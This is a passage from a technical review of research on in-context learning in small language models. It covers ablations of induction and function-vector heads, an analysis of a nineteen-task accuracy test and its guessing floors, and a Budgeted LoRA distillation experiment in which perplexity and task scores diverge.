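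*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations on models with up to 3 billion parameters and recorded the loss at every position in 10,000 documents. Removing 9 per cent of the heads harmed early tokens more when those were function-vector heads than when they were induction heads, except at the first few positions. The harm from removing function-vector heads then levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing through the text. Removing function-vector heads therefore does raise perplexity, but the difference between early and late tokens hides much of the increase.

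Perplexity and few-shot accuracy depend on some of the same heads, but to different degrees. A compressed model could keep its perplexity while losing few-shot accuracy only if the damage to its function-vector heads were slight, or if it compensated by predicting other tokens better. Distillation could allow this compensation because it keeps training the model on ordinary text.

Kapl and colleagues mainly studied two unusual ways of building a model. A depth-grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates the middle ones during training, and the copies then develop separately. A looped model runs some of its layers more than once on each input. The researchers compared one of each with an ordinary 36-layer model, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. In the grown model, the twelve strongest induction heads descended from only four heads in the original layers, ten of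 them from just two.

When the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot scores fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The way a model's layers are built can thus change which heads it relies on. In all three models, however, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot scores more than removing induction heads did. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

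Loss and task accuracy also diverged in the looped model, without any ablation. With about a fifth fewer distinct layers than the ordinary model, it had a higher average loss but solved more grade-school mathematics problems at every number of demonstrations from zero to eight. It led even with no demonstrations, so better in-context learning can't be the whole explanation.

### A visible mechanism and a necessary one

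Before their work on Budgeted LoRA, Sabry and Belz tested whether practice at copying would strengthen a model's induction heads and thereby improve in-context learning (*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, 2025). They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters from scratch and studied them with the nineteen function-style tasks. At each size, they trained one model on ordinary text alone and three on text mixed with short sequences of random tokens that were then repeated. The repeats were in the same order for one model, in reverse for another, and in either order at random for the third.

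The ablations set the outputs of the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer to zero. Each layer has only 12 to 24 heads, so this meant ablating one head per layer, or 4 to 8 per cent of all heads. The table gives the composite score, the mean accuracy over the nineteen tasks, for the ordinarily trained models.

| Parameters | Intact model | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
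|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 5.3 | 4.1 (−22.6%) | 6.2 (+17.0%) |
| 0.5 billion | 9.6 | 8.2 (−14.6%) | 9.2 (−4.2%) |
| 1 billion | 20.0 | 16.1 (−19.5%) | 19.2 (−4.0%) |

The strangest result is that removing random heads improved the smallest model's score by 17 per cent. The score rose 0.9 points from 5.3, and the reported spread across three random seeds is also 0.9. That spread is an average of the spreads for individual tasks, and the composite score should vary less, so chance may not explain the whole rise. Sabry and Belz attribute such gains to noise or a regularising effect. Based on Wang's results, the random selection may also have happened to include heads that suppress right answers.

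Targeted removal lowered the smallest model's score by 1.2 points, but random removal changed it by almost as much. The 22.6 per cent fall is therefore weak evidence of what this model depends on. The evidence is much stronger at a billion parameters, where removing induction heads lowered the score by 3.9 points and removing random heads lowered it by 0.8.

This seems to conflict with the finding that induction heads hardly matter. But Sabry and Belz did not score function-vector heads or exclude them from the ablation, so their experiment resembles the first version of Yin and Steinhardt's, in which removing induction heads also did more harm than removing random heads. Some of the 3.9 points may come from heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads. The models are also small, and several of the nineteen tasks involve copying an item from a list, which induction heads might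 help with directly. Removing induction heads does not always hurt, even on simple patterns. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing three of the strongest ones improved the ten-shot performance of Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as repetition.

Sabry and Belz distinguish a mechanism that is visible in a model from one that is "load-bearing", meaning that the model needs it to do the task. A high induction score shows that a head attends in the right pattern on repeated random tokens, but it takes an ablation to show whether capitalising a word or choosing an item depends on that head.

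Their clearest evidence is that making the mechanism more visible did not reliably improve the scores. At the two smaller sizes, copying practice made induction activity appear two or three layers earlier. At the smallest size, none of the three models given this practice beat the ordinary model, and at 0.5 billion parameters only one of the three did.

The ablations support the distinction less strongly. At a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered the ordinary model's score by 19.5 per cent and the other three models' scores by between 8.7 and 14.5 per cent. But the ordinary model also had the highest induction scores at this size, so the model with the most visible induction heads was also the one that depended on them most. At 0.5 billion parameters, the model with mixed copying practice had eight heads with positive induction scores and the ordinary model had seven, and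 removing induction heads lowered their scores by 1.3 and 1.4 points respectively. Sabry and Belz suggest that copying practice creates several heads that can substitute for one another. That would explain the smaller drops, but testing it would require removing more of those heads together.

### Heads for an unexpected extra step

Some in-context tasks depend on neither of these two sets of heads alone. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied "off-by-one addition" in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. Given 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, the model should complete 3+3= with 7, so it has to add the numbers and then add one more. All six models they tested could do this to some degree and improved with more demonstrations.

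In Gemma 2 9B, they traced the extra step to six heads in the later layers. These heads attend from the final equals sign to the answers in the demonstrations. They call the mechanism function induction because the heads carry over an operation, whereas an ordinary induction head carries over a token. Each head supplies part of the operation. For example, one raises the probability of the original number plus one, and another raises the probability of every digit above the original number.

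With 16 demonstrations the model was right 86 per cent of the time. Replacing the outputs of the six heads reduced this to 0, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The replacement outputs came from prompts with ordinary addition, so they may have introduced a signal to give the ordinary sum as well as removing the signal to add one. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, this is closer to reversing a signal than to deleting it. The experiment shows that the six heads control the extra step of adding one, but a neutral replacement might have left some accuracy.

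In Llama 2 7B, the corresponding heads are in layers 29 to 31, whereas the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues found are all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that their heads are a special case of the function-vector mechanism that acts late because the model has to finish the first step before it can change the result. A compressed model could therefore keep the earlier function-vector heads intact and still fail at tasks of this kind.

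The six heads in Gemma also contribute to other tasks that shift an answer, such as replacing each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet. Replacing the heads' outputs lowered accuracy on that task substantially but not to zero, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Among the nineteen function-style tasks, giving the next capital letter and giving the next item in a sequence look similar to these, but Ye and colleagues did not test whether they use the same heads.

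The results for addition in base 8 show that a model can score respectably with a mechanism that does only part of the task. On two-digit sums that come out the same in base 8 and base 10, the model was right 93 times out of 100. It was right 16 times when it had to adjust both digits of the decimal answer, and 14 times when it had to adjust only the last digit. Its overall accuracy would therefore depend largely on how many of the test sums need no adjustment. With the six heads replaced, the model gave the decimal answer every time.

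## The nineteen-task accuracy test and its control experiments

The composite scores in Sabry and Belz's ablation experiment come from a nineteen-task accuracy test, which they later used on distilled models. The meaning of a score depends on what the tasks require and on how often a model could answer correctly without working out the rule. Sabry and Belz also ran three control experiments on uncompressed models. The results help to establish what the scores mean, and the task-by-task tables contain more evidence than Sabry and Belz discuss.

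### The tasks and the scoring

Ten of the tasks use lists of three or five words. Six ask for the first, middle or last word, and four ask for the word that comes first or last in alphabetical order. Another six involve capitals and small letters, such as capitalising a word or giving its last letter. Of the remaining three, one asks for the next item in a sequence such as the months, one for the previous item, and one for the number of letters in a word.

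Sabry and Belz chose tasks that depend strongly on the prompt, so that memorised facts would matter less. This rules out much of Todd and colleagues' collection, including capital cities, translations and athletes' sports. A model might infer from ten demonstrations that it should name a country's capital, but get Mongolia wrong because it has not memorised that capital. A model that has memorised the capital but failed to infer the rule would also get it wrong. Compression could damage either the memorised fact or the ability to infer the rule, and the score would not show which.

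Memory still plays some part. A model can't name the month after May unless it has stored the order of the months. The letter tasks require spelling, which is hard for a model that receives a common word as a single token rather than as separate letters.

This choice also means that most of the evidence about function vectors comes from tasks the test leaves out. Only one of the six tasks in Todd and colleagues' main results, capitalising a word, is among the nineteen.

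The prompts have the same bare format as in the original study, with no instructions. Each prompt has ten demonstrations, with the input on a line that starts with "Q:" and the answer on a line that starts with "A:". The query follows in the same format, and the prompt stops at the last "A:". Sabry and Belz run each test with three random selections of demonstrations and average the results. The spread they report therefore measures how much a score depends on the demonstrations, not how much it would change if they trained the model again.

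The composite score weights every task equally, and a model gets a point when its top-ranked answer is correct. Sabry and Belz call this measure top-ranked accuracy in one paper and exact match in the other, but their smallest model has identical scores in both, so the procedure is presumably the same. The two descriptions differ only for answers longer than one token. Todd and colleagues count such an answer as correct if its first token is right. Sabry and Belz probably do the same, since they also define their top-three variant by tokens. If so, a model gets the point for a correct first token, whatever it would have written next.

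### What the letter tasks ask for

Sabry and Belz describe most of the letter tasks as returning a whole word. In their table, capitalising the last letter turns *gamma* into *gammA*, and lowercasing the last letter turns *GammA* into *Gamma*. Todd and colleagues' appendix defines the tasks of capitalising and lowercasing the first letter in a similar way, but it does not define the last-letter tasks, and its task list omits word length and alphabetical order. The data are therefore a better guide to the tasks.

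Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, reused the data to test whether relations between words behave like constant offsets inside Llama 2. Wallace and Bau also worked on the original study. In the 2025 paper's examples, the last-letter tasks turn *quilt* into *T* and *OBSERVE* into *e*, and the first-letter tasks turn *remember* into *R* and *RACE* into *r*. The "next capital letter" task turns *ostrich* into *P*, the letter after O, whereas Sabry and Belz describe it as going from *A* to *B*. The plain capitalisation task turns *peach* into *Peach*, but Sabry and Belz describe it as turning *hello* into *HELLO*.

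They call their tasks "adapted" from the collection, so they could have changed the answers, but the scores suggest that they kept the single letters. Several models with no apparent grasp of the last-letter tasks score around 10 per cent on them, which may be the result of guessing single letters. If every answer were a whole word, that score would be a sign of real ability, because almost every test word would have a different answer and a model that always gave the same reply would almost never be right.

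### Scores of the uncompressed models

The table shows per cent accuracy with ten demonstrations for the three models trained only on ordinary text. The examples come from Feucht and colleagues. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for lists of three and five words.

| Task | Example | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word | peach → Peach | 8.0 | 20.7 | 54.8 |
| First letter, as a capital | remember → R | 10.1 | 12.5 | 28.6 |
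| Last letter, as a capital | quilt → T | 4.8 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| First letter, in lower case | RACE → r | 5.5 | 8.4 | 28.5 |
| Last letter, in lower case | OBSERVE → e | 11.1 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Next capital letter | ostrich → P | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Next item | May → June | 3.4 | 8.6 | 16.8 |
| Previous item | twenty → nineteen | 2.5 | 7.7 | 15.1 |
| Word length | pelican → 7 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| First in list | | 10.3 / 8.7 | 25.5 / 19.7 | 69.4 / 55.5 |
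| Middle of list | | 1.7 / 1.6 | 3.3 / 3.0 | 4.2 / 2.7 |
| Last in list | | 2.0 / 1.5 | 3.2 / 2.9 | 4.4 / 3.9 |
| Alphabetically first | | 4.9 / 4.0 | 9.4 / 6.7 | 19.7 / 12.4 |
| Alphabetically last | | 3.4 / 2.5 | 10.2 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 9.9 |
| **Composite** | | **5.3** | **9.6** | **20.0** |

The test separates these models much better than the usual benchmarks do. Their averages on fourteen standard tests, including general knowledge and school mathematics, are 22.7, 23.6 and 24.2. Many of those tests are multiple-choice, and models this small do little better than chance on them. Perplexity falls with size, from 21.8 to 16.0 to 14.1, but the drop between the two larger models is only 12 per cent, while the composite score doubles.

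Much of that rise comes from three tasks, which are capitalising a word and choosing the first item from lists of three and five. Together they provide 47 per cent of the largest model's total and 55 per cent of its gain over the smallest. No model scores above 4.4 per cent on choosing the middle or last item. The model with a composite of 20.0 is therefore fairly good at three tasks, weak at several and close to useless at the rest. Sabry and Belz interpret the low scores as a way to compare models rather than as evidence of high competence.

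### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Sabry and Belz repeated the test with the answers shuffled, with a single demonstration, and with a point for any correct answer among the model's top three. The composites were:

| Condition | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten demonstrations | 5.3 | 9.6 | 20.0 |
| Ten demonstrations, answers shuffled | 5.4 | 9.0 | 17.4 |
| One demonstration | 4.1 | 4.1 | 9.8 |
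| Ten demonstrations, top three answers | 13.3 | 20.6 | 33.4 |

Demonstrations can help a model in two ways, and distinguishing them helps in interpreting the shuffled scores. The model may recognise a kind of task it already learned in training, in which case it needs only enough examples to identify the task. Or it may learn the mapping from inputs to answers by comparing the pairs. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls the first task recognition and the second task learning.

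Label permutation, Sabry and Belz's term for the shuffling, moves the answers around among the ten demonstrations but leaves the inputs in place. In a capitalisation prompt, *peach* might now have the answer *Tiger*, and *tiger* the answer *Chair*. A model can recognise the task as easily as before, because the inputs are still lowercase words and the answers are still capitalised. Learning the task requires the correct pairings, however, so the drop in accuracy measures how much the model relied on learning the mapping. The remaining accuracy doesn't measure recognition alone, because it also includes lucky guesses and habits unrelated to the demonstrations.

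The shuffle doesn't completely remove the rule from the prompt. A random shuffle of ten answers leaves one in its original place on average, and with one-letter answers, two demonstrations may swap identical letters. In the first-item task, every shuffled answer is still the first word of some list in the prompt. These remaining clues make the drop in accuracy too small. But the wrong pairs may also push a model's accuracy below what it would be with no pairs to learn from, which would make the drop too large.

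The smallest model scores no lower when the answers are shuffled. The middle one loses 0.6 points, less than the reported spread of 1.1, and the largest keeps 87 per cent of its score. Sabry and Belz conclude that the two larger models use the pairing of inputs and answers, whereas the smallest relies on the format and on what it learned in training. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* reports a similar trend over a wider range of sizes, finding that as models grow, accuracy tends to improve with correct labels but not with random ones.

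In Sabry and Belz's models, though, accuracy also grows with model size when the answers are shuffled. Between the smallest and the largest model, the composite rises by 14.7 points with correct pairs and by 12.0 with shuffled ones, so about four fifths of the improvement appears even when the pairs are wrong.

The smallest model's result is weak evidence about how it uses demonstrations, because its accuracy had little room to fall. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) avoids this problem by excluding cases where a model given correct labels does no better than random guessing. In the remaining cases, randomising the labels usually made performance significantly worse. The smallest model scores 46 per cent of its total on the five one-letter tasks and word length, where a fixed guess can score points whether or not the demonstrations are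 shuffled.

The same study found that accuracy can be a noisy measure. In Falcon-40B, even with results averaged over 500 random sets of demonstrations, the effect of random labels was clearer in the model's answer probabilities than in its accuracy. Sabry and Belz use three sets and report only accuracy, so they could have missed a small effect in the 0.13B model.

Shuffling can also do little harm to a capable model. In one setting with six demonstrations, *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) found no significant effect from replacing labels at random. This is expected when recognition is enough to do the task, and it agrees with what Min and colleagues found earlier.

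The largest model's scores on individual tasks fit the same explanation. Accuracy at capitalisation falls only from 54.8 to 49.3 per cent, because ten capitalised words make the task obvious even when they are paired with the wrong inputs. Accuracy at giving the first letter barely changes, from 28.6 to 29.0 for capitals and from 28.5 to 27.8 for small letters. More than half of the total loss comes from the two first-item tasks, where accuracy drops from 69.4 to 54.9 and from 55.5 to 42.0.

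### One demonstration and three answers

The 1B model scores 4.4 per cent on capitalisation with one correct demonstration, 49.3 per cent with ten wrongly paired ones, and 54.8 per cent with ten correct ones. For this task, the additional demonstrations help almost entirely by showing what the answers have in common. One pair evidently doesn't specify the task well enough for the model, although a person would probably guess the rule from *peach* and *Peach*.

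First-item accuracy with one demonstration is already 37.0 per cent for lists of three and 32.0 per cent for lists of five, when almost everything else is below 14 per cent. Whatever leads the model to copy the first word needs much less prompting than capitalisation does.

The two smaller models have the same composite, 4.1, with one demonstration and differ only when given more. Going from three demonstrations to one makes almost no difference on the standard benchmarks at any size, while scores on the function-style tasks clearly depend more on the number of demonstrations. The shuffled results show that some of this sensitivity comes from recognition, so sensitivity to demonstrations alone is not evidence that a model learns mappings.

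Every composite rises when the correct answer only has to be among the model's top three. Sabry and Belz describe this as the usual measure for the collection, although Todd and colleagues report top-one accuracy in their appendix. It is mainly useful for showing which other answers the model ranks highly. A model that had narrowed the answer down to the three listed words, but not to one of them, could rank all three at the top and score 100 per cent on every three-word list. The 1B model scores 83.6 on the first word, but only 12.5 on the middle one and 11.0 on the last. The other words in the list are usually not among its top three answers, so it hasn't narrowed the answer down to the list and then failed to choose.

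Sabry and Belz conclude from the controls that absolute scores change but the ranking of their training methods does not. At a billion parameters, in every condition, the model trained only on ordinary text scores higher than the three with copying practice. At half a billion, it drops from second place to last when there is one demonstration, but by less than a point.

### Guessing floors

Todd and colleagues compare few-shot accuracy with a guessing floor, the score a model can reach without inferring the rule. For most tasks, the floor is the share of test items with the most common answer. For list tasks, it is one divided by the number of words in the list, or 33.3 per cent for three words and 20 per cent for five. GPT-J and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 do no better than chance at choosing the alphabetically first word, and Todd and colleagues did not analyse such cases further.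 The nineteen-task test includes four alphabetical tasks, even though its largest model is less than a tenth the size of that Llama 2 model. It does not subtract a floor from any score.

The floors have a large effect on the composite because ten of the nineteen tasks use lists. Imagine a model that always copies a random word from the list and gets everything else wrong. It would score 33.3 on five tasks and 20 on another five, which gives

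(5 × 33.3 + 5 × 20) / 19 = 14.0.

A model that always copies the first word would do slightly better. It would get full marks on the two first-item tasks, none on the middle and last items, and the random score on the four alphabetical ones:

(2 × 100 + 2 × 33.3 + 2 × 20) / 19 = 16.1.

Both figures assume that the alphabetical answers are equally likely to appear at any position in the list. If so, a model with one fixed habit would outscore the 0.5B model and reach four fifths of the 1B model's score. Every distilled student that Sabry and Belz tested has a composite below 14.

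The small models score below these floors because they often produce something that is not in the list. A rise from 5 to 10 may mean only that a model copies a listed word more often. This is a modest form of learning from the prompt, but it doesn't require the model to work out from the demonstrations which word is correct.

For the letter tasks, the floor depends on how common each answer is. If the 26 letters were equally common, always giving the same letter in the "next capital letter" task would be right 3.8 per cent of the time, and three different letters would include the right one 11.5 per cent of the time. The three ordinary models score between 2.4 and 4.9 per cent with one answer and between 12.5 and 15.0 per cent with three, so they show no sign of being able to do this task.

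Sabry and Belz tested twelve models, with four kinds of training at each of three sizes. On another letter task, giving a word's last letter in lower case, five of them scored exactly 10.6 per cent after one demonstration, with the same spread, 1.2. None of the twelve scored higher. Five models of different sizes are unlikely to have learned to spell equally well. More likely, all five ignore the word and give the same replies, which would make 10.6 per cent an estimate of the score a model can get on this task without using the word.

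The models might always answer with one common letter or repeat the letter from the single demonstration. Either habit would produce identical scores if every model received the same test words and demonstrations, which Sabry and Belz do not state explicitly. It would also explain why 10.6 is the highest score, since a model that sometimes gave a different answer without knowing the correct one would usually score lower. With ten demonstrations, the ordinary models score 11.1, 7.7 and 10.5 on this task, so none is clearly above the score the habit would produce.

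Word length shows a similar but weaker pattern. Four of the twelve models score 13.9 per cent with one demonstration, though with different spreads, and none scores higher. Finding the exact floors would require counting the answers in the test items, which is possible because Todd and colleagues have made their data public.

### A default to the first item

Tasks with the same kind of input test learning better than shuffling does. Whether the rule is to choose the first, middle or last word, the model sees a list and an answer taken from it. It can recognize that the task is to pick a word, but it has to learn which one from the example pairs. A model that learns mappings should be able to follow all three rules to some degree.

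On lists of three words, the 1B model's accuracy is 69.4 per cent for the first word, 4.2 per cent for the middle one and 4.4 per cent for the last. The most likely explanation is that it mostly copies the first word regardless of the demonstrations. In experiments by Hendel and colleagues, some larger models did something similar even without demonstrations.

The alphabetical tasks provide a check on whether the 1B model is copying the first word. In a list of three, the word that comes first or last in the alphabet should also be the first word in the list about a third of the time. If the model copies the first word as often here as in the first-item task, it should score about 69.4 / 3 = 23.1 per cent without any knowledge of the alphabet. The same calculation works for the three control conditions, also with the 1B model and lists of three.

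| Condition | First in list | One third of that | Alphabetically first | Alphabetically last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten demonstrations | 69.4 | 23.1 | 19.7 | 20.8 |
| Answers shuffled | 54.9 | 18.3 | 16.6 | 16.1 |
| One demonstration | 37.0 | 12.3 | 13.2 | 13.3 |
| Top three answers | 83.6 | 27.9 | 31.0 | 30.3 |

The prediction is never off by more than 3.5 points, although first-item accuracy more than doubles from the lowest row to the highest. For lists of five with ten demonstrations, the prediction is 55.5 / 5 = 11.1, and the actual scores are 12.4 and 9.9. The model could have produced these results without knowing alphabetical order, as one would expect given that much larger models failed at it.

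This reading is an inference from published averages. It assumes that the lists in the two kinds of task are similar and that the alphabetical answer is equally likely to be in each position. The calculation also ignores correct answers from copying another word. Including them, by adding the model's scores on the middle and last words, raises the prediction with ten demonstrations from 23.1 to 26.0, further above the actual scores. The model therefore seems to copy the first word somewhat less often when only a third of the demonstrations support doing so.

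Shuffling the answers in the demonstrations lowers first-item accuracy by 14.5 points, so part of the 69.4 depends on correct pairs. The model may also learn the first-item rule from the demonstrations and be unable to learn the others, but then it should copy the first word much less often in the alphabetical tasks, where most demonstrations contradict that rule. Sabry and Belz do not report two simple measurements that would settle the question: first-item accuracy with no demonstrations, and how often the model gives the first word when the demonstrations use the last word as the answer.

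The 1B model is also much more accurate on one letter task than the other. It gives the first letter correctly about 28 per cent of the time and the last letter 8 to 10 per cent of the time, and shuffling barely affects its accuracy on first letters. Its accuracy is about the same on next and previous items, at 16.8 and 15.1 per cent. If the model knew the sequences and used the pairs to choose between forwards and backwards, shuffling should roughly halve both scores. They fall only to 15.3 and 13.5 per cent, so the model probably makes little use of the pairs to choose a direction.

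A model's tendency to copy the first word can decide a comparison between models. At half a billion parameters, the model trained to copy in both directions has a worse perplexity than the ordinary model (18.2 against 16.0) but a better composite score (10.4 against 9.6). It scores 35.2 and 28.2 per cent on the two first-item tasks, where the ordinary model scores 25.5 and 19.7. Its advantage on these two tasks adds up to 18.2 points, but its total lead over all nineteen tasks is only about 15 points, so it is slightly behind on the other seventeen combined.

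## The distillation experiment: equal perplexity, different probe scores

Sabry and Belz built their compressed models from the weakest model in the nineteen-task test, which had 0.13 billion parameters and a composite score of 5.3. In the Budgeted LoRA study (2026), they took half of its layers and used several training methods to match the output probabilities of teachers of three sizes. Two of the students had almost the same perplexity, but the one trained with Budgeted LoRA, a method for making a distilled model more efficient to run, got twice as many of the task questions right.

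### Phasing out the original weights

Ordinary LoRA keeps the frozen matrix W in the finished model, whereas Budgeted LoRA phases W out during training. For an input vector x, each matrix in the student is replaced by the sum

y = d · Wx + (α/r) · B((Ax) ⊙ g).

The first term is the dense path, whose retention coefficient d sets how much of the original output remains, from 1 (all) to 0 (none). The second term is the low-rank path. Multiplying by A reduces x to r numbers, ⊙ scales each of them by its own gate in g, and multiplying by B restores the full length of the output. Sabry and Belz set r to 128 and α to 256, so the low-rank output is doubled. The formula is ordinary LoRA when d and all the gates are 1, and the model can run without W when d is 0.

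The student has 42 of these matrices, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part of each of its six layers. Each has its own retention coefficient. If matrix i needs cᵢ multiplications, the share of the dense computation still in use is

Σ dᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ.

A schedule caps this share. The cap is 1 for the first 10 per cent of training, then falls to a final value F by the 30 per cent mark and stays there. As the cap falls, a controller lowers individual coefficients until the total is within it. The two main versions have F = 0.4 and F = 0.0.

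After training, Sabry and Belz delete W wherever d is below 0.001. Where d is high, they add the low-rank product to W, which leaves one ordinary matrix. Where d is in between, they replace dW with a low-rank approximation found by singular value decomposition. They can also remove parts of the low-rank path whose gates have nearly closed. The two main versions hardly used these last two options. At F = 0.0, they deleted all 42 dense matrices, and the low-rank paths kept their full rank of 128. At F = 0.4, nine dense matrices remained, and the average rank was 127.9. Only a trial with F = 0.8 used the approximation, for a single matrix.

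The nine surviving matrices are only 21 per cent of the original 42, but the budget is measured in computation, and the matrices differ in size. Sabry and Belz's earlier study gives dimensions for the 0.13B model that imply 2.36 million weights in each feed-forward matrix and 0.59 or 0.15 million in each attention matrix. The published savings at F = 0.4 imply that 29.5 million weights remain. The weights add up to that total only if all nine surviving matrices are feed-forward. Those nine hold 21.2 million weights, and the low-rank paths of the other 33 hold 8.3 million. The student therefore seems to have lost all its original attention matrices, even at F = 0.4.

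Fading out the original weights is a slightly older idea. In *PC-LoRA*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) multiplied the output of all the pretrained matrices by one factor that fell from 1 to 0 during training. They tested the method on classifying images and film reviews. For the reviews, they removed 93 per cent of the weights outside the embedding layer of the language model BERT. The compressed model was 92.8 per cent accurate, compared with 94.0 per cent for ordinary LoRA. When they trained low-rank matrices alone from the start, accuracy was 50 per cent, which is chance on a two-way task. Sabry and Belz describe F = 0.0 as the closest equivalent to PC-LoRA in their own setting, but they did not run PC-LoRA itself.

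The timing also mattered. With F = 0.0, removing the dense paths at the start of training gave a perplexity of 35.7, while the schedule described above gave 25.1. Stretching the decline over the period from 10 to 90 per cent of training gave 34.8, almost as bad as no schedule, so a more gradual change is not always better. The slow schedule probably did badly because it left the student only the last tenth of training to adjust to its final form, when the learning rate was already close to zero.

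### The students and their teachers

Every student starts with the same six of the 0.13B model's twelve layers: the first, the last and four spaced roughly evenly between them. In short trial runs with full distillation, this selection reached a perplexity of 28.1, compared with 34.1 for the first six layers. The teachers are the ordinarily trained models from the copying study, with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Only the teacher changes between columns of the results.

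All students train on 2.55 billion tokens from The Pile, a large and varied collection of text that the teachers also trained on. Sabry and Belz chose this amount to match the 0.13B model's training, which they say allows a direct comparison. But that model started from random weights, whereas the students inherit already trained layers, so a student that outperforms it has benefited from both rounds of training.

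The study compares three training methods. Full distillation updates every weight in the student. LoRA distillation freezes the inherited weights and trains a rank-128 addition to each of the 42 matrices. Budgeted LoRA starts the same way, then withdraws the inherited weights. All three use the same mixture of teacher matching and ordinary prediction.

### Perplexity and composite scores

The table gives each student's perplexity (PPL, lower is better) and composite score (higher is better). The last row gives the teachers' results, with composite scores from Sabry and Belz's earlier study.

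| Training method | 0.13B teacher: PPL | Composite | 0.5B teacher: PPL | Composite | 1B teacher: PPL | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distillation | 20.88 | 4.8 | 18.26 | 10.4 | 17.86 | 12.4 |
| LoRA distillation | 24.32 | 4.3 | 26.06 | 2.8 | 26.50 | 2.7 |
| Budgeted LoRA, F = 0.4 | 24.34 | 3.9 | 26.19 | 4.4 | 26.58 | 5.6 |
| Budgeted LoRA, F = 0.0 | 25.13 | 3.8 | 28.45 | 4.0 | 28.86 | 5.0 |
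| *Teacher itself* | 21.8 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 20.0 |

With the 1B teacher, LoRA distillation and Budgeted LoRA at F = 0.4 differ by only 0.3 per cent in perplexity, but their composite scores are 2.7 and 5.6 respectively. The reported spreads over three selections of demonstrations are 0.5 and 0.7, so the choice of demonstrations is unlikely to explain the 2.9-point gap. Budgeted LoRA at F = 0.0 has 9 per cent worse perplexity than LoRA distillation, but its composite score is nearly twice as high. Choosing among these three students by perplexity alone would therefore select LoRA distillation, which performs worst on the tasks.

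With the 0.13B teacher, LoRA distillation scores 4.3 and the two versions of Budgeted LoRA score 3.9 and 3.8. These differences are no larger than the reported spreads, so they aren't evidence that LoRA distillation is better, but they do show that Budgeted LoRA's advantage depends on the teacher. Moving from the 0.13B to the 1B teacher lowers LoRA distillation's composite by 1.6 points and raises that of Budgeted LoRA at F = 0.4 by 1.7, so about half of the advantage comes from LoRA distillation getting worse.

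How much a student retains depends on the reference model. Sabry and Belz plot the scores against the 0.13B model that supplied the students' layers. Relative to that model, with the 1B teacher, Budgeted LoRA at F = 0.4 retains 106 per cent and LoRA distillation 51 per cent. Relative to the 1B teacher, the same students retain 28 and 14 per cent. The 106 per cent reflects a student score of 5.6 against 5.3 for the 0.13B model, a difference smaller than the spread. After a further 2.55 billion tokens and with a teacher almost four times as accurate, the student is about as good at these tasks as the model it was cut from.

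When the teacher is large, full distillation does far better than the other methods on both perplexity and the composite score. The two students with a perplexity below 19 have composites above 10, and the other ten have composites below 6. Perplexity therefore separates the students whose weights were all trainable from the rest, but it ranks the rest badly.

The fully distilled students show that perplexity and the composite score can also rank models differently when no low-rank matrices are involved. The student with the 1B teacher has a perplexity of 17.86 and a composite of 12.4, while the 0.5B model, trained in the ordinary way, has a better perplexity of 16.0 but a lower composite of 9.6. Learning from a strong teacher seems to have helped this student more on the tasks than on ordinary text.

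Distillation can also weaken in-context learning. In *Distilled Pretraining*, Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) studied models that learn from a teacher during pretraining, the main stage of training on general text. Distillation has a long record of improving statistical modelling, but these models were worse at in-context learning, particularly the kind associated with induction heads. Both studies support measuring in-context learning separately, though neither gives a reason to expect distillation in general to strengthen or weaken it.

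### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

As the teacher grows, full distillation lowers perplexity, but the low-rank methods do worse. Sabry and Belz suggest this is a capacity gap, a known effect in which a student learns less from a stronger teacher because it cannot imitate that teacher well enough. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the effect with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. As the teacher improved, the divergence between its probabilities and the student's kept growing, and beyond some point the student's loss on text began to rise.

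They concluded that the gap depends on what the student can learn, including how well training can optimise it, and that a size difference is only one special case. This fits Sabry and Belz's results, since the student has the same six layers under full and LoRA distillation. Full distillation can change all the student's weights and so reorganise it to match a strong teacher, while LoRA only allows low-rank corrections to weights inherited from a weak model. But a capacity gap doesn't explain why Budgeted LoRA's composite rises from 3.9 to 5.6 while its perplexity worsens from 24.34 to 26.58.

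The distillation temperature may account for part of the worsening. Four fifths of the training loss depends on matching the teacher's probabilities after a temperature of 3 has flattened them, whereas perplexity uses the student's unflattened probabilities. A student could therefore get better at matching the teacher's preferences among tokens while becoming overconfident or underconfident on ordinary text, which would raise its perplexity without making its top-ranked answers worse. If this happened to different degrees under the two low-rank methods, students with equal perplexity would have learned different amounts from the teacher.

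Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1. Sabry and Belz chose 3 after short runs with the 0.13B teacher on a fortieth of the tokens used in full training. In the runs they report, they changed the temperature together with λ, the weight on matching the teacher. A temperature of 1 with λ at 0.3 gave a perplexity of 29.01, and a temperature of 3 with λ at 0.8 gave 27.84, so it's unclear which change lowered the perplexity. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that larger teachers may need other temperatures and that separate tuning might improve both LoRA distillation and Budgeted LoRA.

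### Size, speed and training cost

The method is meant to produce a smaller model, and that model also has the higher composite score. The table covers the 42 matrices that Budgeted LoRA replaces. It gives training cost relative to full distillation and speed relative to the uncompressed six-layer student. The weight counts are calculated from the model's dimensions and the published savings.

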